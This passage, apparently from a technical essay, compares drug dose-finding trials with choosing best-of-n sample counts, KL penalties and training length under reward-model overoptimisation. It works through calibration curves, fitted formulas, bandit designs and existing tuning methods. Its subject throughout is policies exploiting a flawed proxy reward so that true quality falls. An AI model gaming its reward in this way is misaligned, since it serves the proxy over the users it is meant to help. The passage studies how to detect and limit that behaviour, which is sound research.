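The first term is largest at small n but shrinks fastest. The negative second term outweighs the other two from n = 3 to n = 44. The third starts tiny but hardly shrinks, and from n = 45 it makes the total positive again. Two turning points in Q produce two in V(n) because each rise or fall in Q can dominate in turn.

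If Q has a single peak, at quantile u*, this can happen only once. Increasing n by one multiplies the contribution from each quantile by u. Every rise in Q occurs at or below u*, so its contribution shrinks faster than that of any fall above u*. The losses therefore grow relative to the gains, and once an extra sample stops helping, no later one can help. A developer can then safely stop at the first n where another sample brings no improvement, provided the measurements are accurate enough to identify it.

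V(n) can also have fewer turning points than Q. If the dip in the counterexample runs only from u = 0.90 to u = 0.91, Q still falls and rises again, but V(n) rises throughout because the samples that land above the dip outweigh those that land in it.

A similar result holds for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. If the average true reward of answers rises and then falls as their proxy reward increases, the policy's average true reward has at most one peak as λ increases. This follows from Karlin's theorem because subtracting a constant from the average true reward at each proxy reward gives a function that does not depend on λ.

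In both cases, the single peak in V(n) or in the policy's true reward depends on a single peak in the reward model's calibration. This single peak in calibration is an empirical assumption, like the one Zang and colleagues make about drugs. Gui and colleagues' programming results are compatible with it, because a single turning point in Q can produce either a rise followed by a fall or a fall from the start.

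Those results can't rule out a second turn at higher scores, because each prompt had only 32 answers. In the counterexample, Q rises again only in the top 0.1% of answers, and 97% of sets of 32 contain no such answer. From n = 3 to n = 32, the developer would see only a steady decline.

### How averaging can create extra peaks

Even if every prompt has a single-peaked calibration curve, the average over prompts may have several peaks. Gui and colleagues point out that this can happen when easy prompts peak early and hard ones late.

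Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. On the easy prompts, 40% of answers are correct, all between quantiles 0.5 and 0.9. On the hard prompts, about 1% of answers are correct, all between quantiles 0.99 and 0.9999.

| Samples (n) | Correct on easy prompts | Correct on hard prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 3% | 32% |
| 25 | 7% | 22% | 15% |
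| 463 | 0% | 95% | 47% |
| 20,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Accuracy has one peak on easy prompts and one on hard prompts, but the average curve has two. A developer who stopped at the first decline would choose n = 3 and get 32% of answers right. With the best single setting, n = 463, 47% of answers are right, but nearly all the answers to easy prompts are wrong. Using 3 samples for easy prompts and 463 for hard ones would raise accuracy to 77%. Gui and colleagues recommend examining prompts individually or in groups when the average curve has more than one peak.

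Averaging over patients can have the same effect. Suppose the two ends of a drug with the hook effect bind equally tightly, and half of the patients clear the drug so quickly that they need m times the dose to reach the same concentration. If response is proportional to the amount of three-part complex, both groups have the same single-peaked curve, but the faster group's peak is at m times the dose. A short calculation shows that the average of the two curves has two peaks only if m is greater than (2 + √3)², or about 14.

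Even when m is 30, the dip is shallow, with the average response falling from 57% of the maximum at each peak to 52% between them. The doses at the two peaks differ 16-fold, so a trial with a fourfold range of doses, like many in the 2014 collection, could not include both.

For this mechanism at least, the calculation supports the judgement that multiple peaks are rare within the range a trial tests. The support is weaker for best-of-n, because developers can easily increase n by a factor of 1,000 or more. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the two groups peak at values of n that differ by a factor of about 150.

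If the dose-response curve in a trial did have two peaks, the isotonic design could miss the higher one. Investigators who found a lower response rate just above the first peak would move back down and might never try the higher doses. Some designs choose a separate dose for each subgroup, but investigators must define the subgroups in advance and divide an already small number of patients among them.

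## Fitted curves and what they get wrong

The assumption of a single peak restricts only the order of the response rates. A formula also fixes how steeply the curve rises, where it bends and how it continues beyond the last measurement. For curves that rise and then fall, both fields use a quadratic. Zang and colleagues use

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + βd + γd²

for the response rate p at dose d. Gao and colleagues use

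R = αd − βd²

for the average gold score R under best-of-n, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The table compares these with the other formulas that have come up so far.

| Formula | Can it level off? | Can it fall? | Far beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emax curve, for a drug that helps | Yes, gradually | No | Approaches a ceiling |
| Logistic curve with a plateau | Yes, abruptly | No | Stays at the plateau |
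| Quadratic logistic curve with a peak | No | Yes | Response rate approaches 0% |
| Best-of-n formula, αd − βd² | No | Yes | Falls without limit |
| Reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β ln d) | No | Yes | Falls without limit |

### What a quadratic forces

A quadratic has equal values at equal distances on either side of its peak. In the earlier best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, so it is 1.05 at both d = 1.5 (about 25 samples) and d = 3.5 (about 570,000 samples). Measurements at small n therefore largely determine what the formula predicts at very large n.

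In a trial with five equally spaced doses and a peak at the third, symmetry means doses 2 and 4 have the same response rate, as do doses 1 and 5. The true rates in Zang and colleagues' scenario 3 are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 55%, which is far from symmetrical. If a statistician fitted the quadratic to a very large number of patients spread equally over the doses, the estimates would be 17%, 45%, 65%, 69% and 60%. Dose 4 still has the highest estimate, but its lead over dose 3 shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4.

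With 30 patients, chance can easily reverse such a small lead. In the simulations, the quadratic design chose dose 3 in 35% of trials and dose 4 in 36%, while the isotonic design chose dose 3 in 17% and dose 4 in 53%. The quadratic design did much better on rates of 40%, 60%, 80%, 70% and 55%, probably because those rates are closer to symmetrical.

A quadratic also turns a plateau into a peak. Suppose the true rates are 10%, 30%, 50%, 50% and 50%. With the same large number of patients, the fitted rates are 11%, 30%, 47%, 54% and 48%. If all the doses are safe, the statistician would recommend dose 4, although dose 3 works equally well. The statistician would also report a fall in efficacy at dose 5 that does not exist. More patients would not correct either mistake.

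The third consequence is unlimited decline. On the log-odds scale this does little harm, because the response rate approaches zero but never becomes negative. Gao and colleagues use formulas with no such floor, and write that the β term leads to "an unbounded loss of utility" in the limit. Unlimited decline is possible in principle for their learned gold score, which has no lowest possible value, but not for accuracy or any other true reward with a lower limit.

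As n grows, best-of-n returns answers from an increasingly narrow band at the top of the proxy ranking. Gui and colleagues prove that the average true reward V(n) therefore approaches the value of the calibration curve Q(u) at the top of that ranking. If V(n) falls, it must eventually level off.

In the earlier example of a flawed reward model, only 10% of the answers it scored in the top 1% were correct, so accuracy must settle at 10% as n grows. A quadratic can miss this badly. The last column gives the predictions of a quadratic in d that matches the true accuracy at n = 1, 4 and 64.

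| Samples (n) | True accuracy | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| 64 | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | −24.0% |

Fitting the quadratic to the log-odds of a correct answer, as Zang and colleagues do for tumour response, would prevent negative predictions of accuracy. The predicted accuracy would still fall towards zero instead of levelling off at 10%.

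### Formulas that cannot fall

An Emax curve has the opposite weakness, because it misses any fall in efficacy. The recommended dose may still be right.

Riviere and colleagues' plateau design also assumes that efficacy never falls as dose rises, but they tested it on curves where it does. In one scenario, four safe doses had true response rates of 10%, 35%, 60% and 30%, and each trial had 36 patients. The version that randomises between likely starting points of the plateau chose dose 3 in 74% of trials and dose 4 in only 4%.

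The formula cannot describe the drop at dose 4, but a plateau that starts at dose 3 fits the results better than a further rise. The design recommends the lowest dose on the plateau, so it picks dose 3, the true peak. The fitted curve still wrongly gives dose 4 the same response rate as dose 3.

The version that requires a minimum worthwhile gain chose dose 3 in only 49% of trials, so the decision rule matters as well as the formula. Similarly, a developer who mistook a peak for a plateau would do little harm by choosing the smallest setting on the supposed plateau, but could do considerable harm by choosing the largest.

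Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning also use a formula that cannot fall. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) relates the pass rate on held-out problems to the amount of computation, C, with an S-shaped curve. In the version that *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives, it is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the amount of computation that gives half of the possible improvement, and B the steepness. Algebraically, this is the fuller Emax formula, with C as the dose, C_mid as ED50 and B as λ. It suits a pass rate that rises towards a ceiling, but fitting it to a true reward that had begun to fall would produce a plateau instead of the decline.

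### Why trial statisticians accept strong formulas

If a trial divides thirty patients equally among five doses, each dose gets six patients. If three of the six respond, the exact 95% confidence interval for the response rate runs from 12% to 88%. Fitting a formula to all the data uses the results from every dose to estimate the response rate at each one, which reduces this uncertainty if the formula is roughly right.

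Early in a trial, even a simple formula can be too flexible. Suppose none of the three patients given dose 1 responds and all three given dose 2 do. A steeper curve then always fits better, so there is no best-fitting slope.

Zang and colleagues make such extreme slopes improbable by giving β and γ a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 2.5 for doses with a standard deviation of 0.5. Halving or doubling that scale hardly affected the quadratic design, which found the right dose in 59% to 61% of trials in the scenario they used for this test.

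Riviere and colleagues instead replace milligrams with a dose scale based on doctors' expectations. Before the trial, doctors guess the response rate at each dose, and statisticians choose dose values that make the formula reproduce those guesses. If the starting intercept is 0 and the starting slope is 1, a dose with a guessed response rate of 20% gets the value ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, and one with a guess of 50% gets 0. Gao and colleagues can't choose the values on their horizontal axis this way, because the KL divergence already fixes them.

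For toxicity, statisticians often estimate only one coefficient. *Using Joint Models in Phase I Dose‐Finding Designs in Oncology* describes the one-parameter "empiric" model as widely recognised to perform better than the two-parameter logistic model. The empiric model raises the guessed toxicity rates to a common power, much as Wages does with candidate efficacy curves.

A rising toxicity curve crosses the acceptable limit only once, so the estimate mainly has to be accurate near that crossing, which may explain why such a rigid formula can work well. Finding a peak is harder because the statistician must compare doses on both sides of it, and an error on either side can change the recommendation.

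A rigid formula performs worse as the number of doses increases. Zang and colleagues explain that the quadratic design did worse with eight doses than with four because a curve with more doses tends to have more local features, which a quadratic cannot follow.

Fitting the quadratic to their true rates shows the problem, again with equally spaced doses and a very large number of patients on each. With four doses, the true rates are 40%, 80%, 45% and 20%, and the fit reduces the best dose's lead over the next best from 35 points to 11. With eight doses, the true rates are 40%, 55%, 80%, 60%, 45%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and the fit reduces the lead from 20 points to less than one. The isotonic and local logistic designs also did somewhat worse with more doses, which Zang and colleagues attribute mainly to having fewer patients per dose.

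### Predicting beyond the measurements

Gao and colleagues had far more observations than a trial provides, and used their formulas mainly to predict what happens under stronger optimisation or with a different reward model. They successfully extrapolated from 1,000 to 60,000 samples, but this extended the range by only about 30% on the best-of-n formula's own scale, from d = 2.4 to d = 3.2.

The experiments offer less support for the formulas as general laws. Gao and colleagues excluded two very small proxies that were hardly better than chance and did not follow the trend. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. Under best-of-n, the score looked almost linear in d, but a straight line fitted it poorly. With both methods, their fits underestimated the proxy score at higher KL divergences.

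Another flaw in the reinforcement-learning formula is its infinite slope at d = 0, where Gao and colleagues accept that the formula probably does not hold. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but this predicted the later scores much less well. Using a power of d instead also removed the problem but added a coefficient. In the best fits the power was small, which makes the curve nearly the same as the logarithmic one. They chose the logarithmic formula because it predicted well, so its success does not show what mechanism produces the curve.

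A close fit can also fail to show which of several formulas is right. For Aouad and colleagues' smallest proxies, the peak gold score fitted a line in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, about as well as a line in ln M. R², the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, was 0.992 for √(ln M) and 0.990 for ln M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) is almost a straight line in ln M. If the two curves agree at both ends of that range, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise.

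The difference matters more for predictions. For a further thousandfold increase in data, to 300 million comparisons, the square-root form predicts a gain 85% as large as the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, while the plain logarithm predicts one 111% as large.

The ceiling in the S-shaped curve is similarly hard to estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a straight line in ln C instead, because its training runs were too short to estimate the ceiling well. Of the two invented curves below, one has a ceiling of 40 percentage points of improvement and B = 1, and the other has a ceiling of 60 percentage points and B = 0.75.

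| Computation (C) | Improvement, ceiling of 40 | Improvement, ceiling of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 27.4 |
| 100 | 39.6 | 56.4 |

A developer with results only between C = 0.5 and C = 2 could hardly tell these curves apart. Pfizer's statisticians had the same problem estimating the ED50 of the cholesterol drug, because its effect was still rising at the highest tested dose.

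*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that the S-shaped curve and the straight line both fitted the observed results with an average R² above 0.99. In mathematics, their predictions were highly reliable up to twice the computation used for fitting, but more variable in coding and planning. The straight line can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually predict a pass rate above 100%.

### What a pool of answers cannot reveal

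A developer who draws 1,000 answers to each prompt can estimate V(n) for every n up to 1,000 without any formula. How much could this miss about larger n? Gui and colleagues answer by comparing two calibration curves that are identical except in the top fraction δ of scores. Best-of-n can give different results only if the winning answer comes from that top fraction, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. The two averages therefore differ by at most

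(highest true reward − lowest true reward) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ).

If δ = 0.001 and the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the difference at n = 32 is at most 1 − 0.999³², or 3.2 percentage points. At n = 1,000, it can reach 63 points. If a developer tests 500 prompts and about half the answers are correct, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points either way, so at n = 32 the test could miss even the worst possible defect in the top thousandth.

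Drawing more answers moves this limit but does not remove it. A defect in the top hundred-thousandth of scores changes accuracy by at most one percentage point at n = 1,000, but by up to 63 points at n = 100,000. Gui and colleagues prove that a curve that keeps rising across a pool of any size could still fall back to the average of a random answer at some larger n. They advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the pool size.

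Predicting further requires an assumption about the reward model's errors. For errors that are independent of quality, Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above each level. A line that keeps getting steeper suggests Gaussian errors, a constant slope suggests Laplace errors, and a line that flattens out suggests heavy tails. They did not try this on the public collection, which has only 32 answers per prompt. Even a larger pool might contain no rare, heavy-tailed errors, and then the plot would not show them.

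Isotonic regression has a similar limit in a dose-finding trial, because it gives no estimate for an untried dose. The quadratic gives one, but it can be badly wrong. If the first three doses have response rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, fitting it through those points predicts 74% at dose 4 and 82% at dose 5. In Zang and colleagues' scenario 3, the true rates are 80% and 55%. The prediction is fairly close at dose 4 but misses the fall at dose 5. Investigators in these trials go up only one level at a time, so they would have results from dose 4 before they had to decide about dose 5.

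## Choosing how hard to optimise with a dose-finding rule

Investigators who distrust a fitted curve can raise the dose one level, look at the results and then choose the next dose. A developer could choose the number of samples, the strength of the KL penalty or the length of training in the same way. The optimal biological dose is the lowest dose that achieves the maximum benefit. A developer would likewise want the least optimisation that achieves the maximum benefit, because further samples and training steps use computing power.

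If the curve has a single peak, drug researchers and model developers can both raise the setting until the results stop improving, then keep the best one. This works reliably only if the measurements are accurate. Suppose the true shares of good answers at three successive settings are 50%, 56% and 60%, and people judge 100 answers at each. About one time in five, the second setting will look no better than the first, and the developer will stop too early.

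Riviere and colleagues find the start of a plateau by setting a minimum worthwhile gain, a rule that would also suit a developer. In the earlier best-of-n example, the gold score rose from 1.08 with 32 samples to 1.18 with 100 and 1.25 with 1,407. A developer who required each of these steps to add at least 0.08 would stop at 100 samples and use over 90% less computation than with 1,407.

### Doses as slot machines

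In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines, called arms, with unknown payout rates and must decide which to play next. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) treats each dose as an arm and each patient as one play.

They use Thompson sampling, in which the next patient's chance of receiving a dose equals the probability, given the results so far, that the dose is the best one. If two of six patients have responded at one dose and three of six at another, and nothing else is known, there is a 70% probability that the second dose has the higher response rate. If "best" means most effective, the next patient has a 70% chance of receiving the second dose and a 30% chance of receiving the first.

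Investigators can define the "best" dose as they like. For targeted drugs, Aziz and colleagues look for the optimal biological dose. A developer could choose how hard to optimise in the same way, with average true reward in place of the response rate and a separately measured harm in place of toxicity. Nobody appears to have tried such a design on a reward model, so we can only infer from the trial simulations how well it would work.

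The simplest version of Thompson sampling estimates each dose separately and assumes nothing about the shape of the curve. Aziz and colleagues prove that, when the goal is to find the maximum tolerated dose, the number of patients given any particular wrong dose grows only with the logarithm of N, the total number of patients. If the best dose has the target toxicity rate of 30% and another has 50%, the main term in their upper bound is about 11.5 × ln N patients on the worse dose. For N = 36 this is 41, more than the number of patients in the trial, so the guarantee is useless. For N = 10,000 it is 106, or about 1% of patients.

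The simulations show the same weakness in small trials. In one scenario with six doses and 36 patients, this version found the right dose in 20% of trials, hardly better than the 17% expected from guessing. Thompson sampling with a rising toxicity curve found it in 47%. A standard design that uses the same curve but always picks the dose that currently looks best found it in 54%.

Kojima (2022), in *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, added Thompson sampling to two simple designs that do not fit a curve. Thompson sampling never improved the choice of dose in simulated trials of 36 patients. When the highest dose was the right one, it cut one design's success rate from 49% to 17%. Kojima explains that random draws vary too much when so few patients have received each dose. Replacing the draws with averages removed most of the loss.

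The method did better in trials designed to find a plateau. Aziz and colleagues combined it with Riviere and colleagues' plateau formula and allowed only doses that seemed safe and reasonably effective. In simulations with six doses and 60 patients, this version beat Riviere and colleagues' own design in five of the six scenarios where a plateau began at a tolerable dose. It also gave fewer patients an overly toxic dose, but fewer received the best dose during the trial.

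The single-peak assumption affects which doses are worth testing. *Multimodal Bandits* (Réveillard and Combes, 2025) explains that with only one peak, the best long-run strategy concentrates its testing on the best arm and its immediate neighbours. It also shows that this local search is not always best when there may be several peaks. The first result supports moving one dose at a time in a trial with a single peak, but a developer who cannot rule out a second peak at a much larger n should also test settings far from the current best.

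Thompson sampling is also designed to treat patients well during the trial, which matters less to a developer whose test answers never reach users. Aziz and colleagues mention another kind of bandit method that is designed only to identify the best arm. Its probability of error falls exponentially as the trial grows. They consider it less suitable for patients on ethical grounds. That objection does not apply when test answers are discarded, but it would if the developer tested settings on real users who each saw one answer.

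### One pool of answers gives the whole curve

For best-of-n, a developer usually doesn't need a rule for choosing which n to test next, because a single pool of scored and labelled answers is enough to evaluate every n up to the size of the pool.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the method. Instead of running best-of-n repeatedly, the developer considers every possible set of n answers from the pool and averages the true rewards of the winners. In a pool of K answers, ranked from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, the answer at rank j wins this share of the sets:

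C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The answer at rank j wins when the other n − 1 answers all come from the j − 1 below it.

In the example below, a reward model ranks five answers to one prompt, and only the third and fourth are correct. The columns show how often each answer wins.

| Rank by proxy reward | True reward | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
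|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Average true reward | | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

For example, the five answers form ten possible pairs, and the answer ranked fourth from the bottom is selected in the three pairs where the other answer ranks lower. Five labels are enough to compute the whole curve, which peaks at n = 2. One prompt provides little evidence, so a developer would average the curves over hundreds of prompts. Gui and colleagues use the same formula and note that it is unbiased for every n up to K.

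Labelling whole pools may still cost too much if people have to judge the answers. A cheaper method is to put each prompt's answers in random order and label only those that the reward model scores above all earlier ones. The jth answer does so with probability 1/j, so a pool of 32 needs on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/32, or about 4.1 labels. A pool of 1,000 needs about 7.5. These labels cover every answer that best-of-n would have returned at any n for that order. The estimate is noisier than one from a fully labelled pool, but the developer can spend the savings on more prompts.

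### How many observations each field needs

To compare two independent groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

In two of Zang and colleagues' scenarios, the response rate drops from 80% at dose 4 to 55% at dose 5. A trial would need about 51 patients per dose to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop with a two-sided test at the 5% level, which corresponds to the factor of 7.85 in the sample-size calculation. A trial that divides 30 patients equally among five doses has six on each.

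The two clearest rises and falls that Gui and colleagues found with real reward models were much smaller, with drops of about six percentage points. Near a success rate of 50%, detecting a drop that size takes about 1,090 observations per group, over twenty times as many. A developer would need nearly 2,200 human judgements to compare two values of n, if each n had its own prompts and people judged one answer per prompt.

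Testing both settings on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because only prompts where the result changes count towards the difference. Suppose that at the larger n, 13% of prompts go from a right answer to a wrong one and 7% go the other way. About 430 prompts are then enough to detect the six-point drop. Most patients can't take two doses under the same conditions, so their responses usually can't be paired like this.

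Gui and colleagues' results show how much a shared pool can help. With 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, the 95% margin of error for their six-point drop was 2.8 points. Two separate groups of 500 single answers would have a margin of about 6.2 points if accuracy was near 50%, too wide to establish the drop. However, the pool required 128,000 correctness checks, which a computer can do far more cheaply than people.

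### Training runs are more like patients

Reinforcement learning lacks this shortcut, because the counterpart of a patient is a whole training run. If results vary between runs of the same setting with a standard deviation of three points, detecting a three-point difference between two penalty strengths takes about 16 runs at each strength. A developer who can do only a few runs could benefit from drug-trial methods such as fitting a curve across settings, which uses the results at each setting to improve the estimates at the others.

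Choosing when to stop is easier because developers can save copies of the policy during a run, called checkpoints, and test them afterwards in any order. If true reward rises steadily to one peak and then falls steadily, and the measurements are accurate, testing six well-chosen checkpoints is enough to find the best of 20. The developer tests two in the middle, rules out those that can no longer be the best, and repeats with the rest. Plateaus and noisy measurements make this search unreliable. Investigators can't search doses this way in a single patient, because the patient's disease and earlier treatment affect how well the next dose works.

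Earlier experiments can suggest a range to test. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true reward began to fall. It is sensible to test values near 10 nats, but that figure is not a safe limit for other reward models, because Gao and colleagues found that true reward peaks at a different KL divergence depending on the reward model's size and training data.

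A developer can also use a labelled pool to estimate roughly which penalty to try, by applying the ideal policy's weights, e^(r/β), to the pool and estimating the true reward at each penalty strength. Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson as a practical substitute for this policy. It draws a random number of samples and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. If proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the ideal policy's at the same average proxy reward. But training often falls well short of the ideal, so the penalty that does best on the pool may not do best in a real run.

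### Existing methods for choosing n

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune uses a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards to look for the n at which the slope of the average true reward is zero. It needs these rewards only once, for calibration, and can also tune best-of-Poisson or soft best-of-n.

HedgeTune relies on the false theorem that true reward has at most one turning point. In the counterexample, the slope is zero both at the first peak and at the bottom of the dip, so a method that only looks for a zero slope could return either point. A developer with a labelled pool can avoid this by calculating the average true reward for every n and choosing the n with the highest average.

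In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set the proxy and true rewards to be identical except in the top 5% of scores, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. From about n = 50 upwards, the best setting of soft best-of-n gave 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. The test shows that tuning can correct a known kind of flaw, but it doesn't measure how often real reward models have that flaw.

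They also tested trained reward models on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Tuning found the peak when true reward rose and then fell, but the best choice was to ignore the reward model when it was unhelpful throughout. A gold model supplied the roughly 10 million true scores, far more than people could provide.

Gui and colleagues tested whether a limit on n chosen with one set of prompts would still help on others. For each of their 65 pairs of task and reward model, they divided the prompts in half. If the four top-scoring answers in one half were less accurate than average, they capped n at whichever of eight values between 1 and 32 worked best there. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half and repeated the test with the halves swapped. Separate prompts are important because the cap that looks best in one half may do so partly by chance.

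| | All 65 pairs | The six pairs with poor top-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from the cap (percentage points) | 0.85 | 9.2 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.19 to 1.68 | 5.2 to 13.8 |
| Average gain from tuned soft best-of-n | 0.68 | 9.2 |

The six pairs account for nearly all of the average gain, since 9.2 × 6/65 is 0.85. For four of them the best n was 1, so the cap amounts to not using the reward model. Soft best-of-n worked about as well, so there is little reason to prefer a hard limit.

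Ordinary ranking accuracy was also nearly as good a warning sign as the accuracy of the top four answers. In comparisons between a half where the cap clearly helped and one where it didn't, the first looked riskier 97% of the time by ranking accuracy and 98% of the time by top-four accuracy. But the two measures can disagree, as they did for one of the simulated reward models.

A cap needs retesting when the language model changes, because the same reward model can help with one model's answers and harm another's. Dose-finding has a similar problem when the best dose differs between groups of patients, but a developer can recalibrate the cap in hours if a computer can check the answers.

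### A ceiling on the proxy reward

An earlier method limits the proxy reward itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) define the "proxy point" as the level of proxy reward beyond which true quality falls. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether both replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text measures as a stand-in for true quality.

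Moskovitz and colleagues trained the model on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, to find the proxy points. Quality, averaged over five runs, rose and then fell in both cases. They also fitted a surface of quality as a function of both rewards, and its peak was not where the separate proxy points would place it. The rewards are correlated, so a limit that suits one reward alone may be wrong when training uses both.

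Training can then aim for these limits. One version keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each average reward to equal its limit. It increases the weight on a reward when that reward's average is below the limit and reduces the weight when the average is above. Another version maximises the rewards without letting them exceed their limits.

This is the closest existing equivalent of a toxicity limit, because both rule out settings that take a measured quantity too far. But doctors set a toxicity limit before the trial, based on how much harm they will accept, while developers have to estimate a proxy point from true quality. The proxy reward also isn't a harm, so its ceiling is more like the upper end of a haemoglobin target, above which a higher reading no longer means a healthier patient.

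Finding the ceiling also requires going past it, which investigators couldn't plan to do with a toxic dose. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline with a single learned reward model. It finds the proxy point by training without a penalty and plotting the results against a gold model. With only one reward, a developer who has done this could keep the best checkpoint instead. The ceiling is more useful with several rewards, because one may need to stop rising long before another, and then no single stopping point suits both.

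Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a version that searches for the proxy points during a single run by measuring true quality from time to time. They say a simple but expensive alternative is to have people rate new answers throughout training and to stop when the ratings decline.

### When the labels are a proxy too

All these methods need a measure of true reward, and in practice that measure is imperfect. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, or a stronger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. OpenAI points out that even human preferences can fail to capture what matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises the question of how closely paid annotators' judgements match what users want.

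Random errors in the labels do limited harm. If four settings are equally good and people judge 1,000 answers at each, the one that looks best will on average appear about 1.6 percentage points better than it is. More labels shrink this error. Comparing only a few settings also gives the optimiser little opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training directly against the judge would bring back the original problem.

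More labels don't correct errors that the judge shares with the reward model. Suppose both score polished but wrong answers too highly, and the results are as follows.

| Samples (n) | Answers the judge approves | Answers that help users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 58% | 56% |
| 16 | 63% | 58% |
| 64 | 66% | 54% |

The developer would choose n = 64, although n = 16 helps more users. More labels from the same judge would only make the wrong choice look more certain. A cancer trial that chooses the dose by tumour response can make the same mistake when survival peaks at a lower dose.

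*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the final system with human judgements kept out of training, adversarial prompts (written to provoke failures), safety tests and calibration checks. Such tests help most when their errors have different causes from the reward model's. If a developer can use the best measure, such as whether users solved their problem, at only two or three settings, at least one should be lower than the one the judge scores highest, because errors the judge shares with the reward model tend to make the chosen setting too high.
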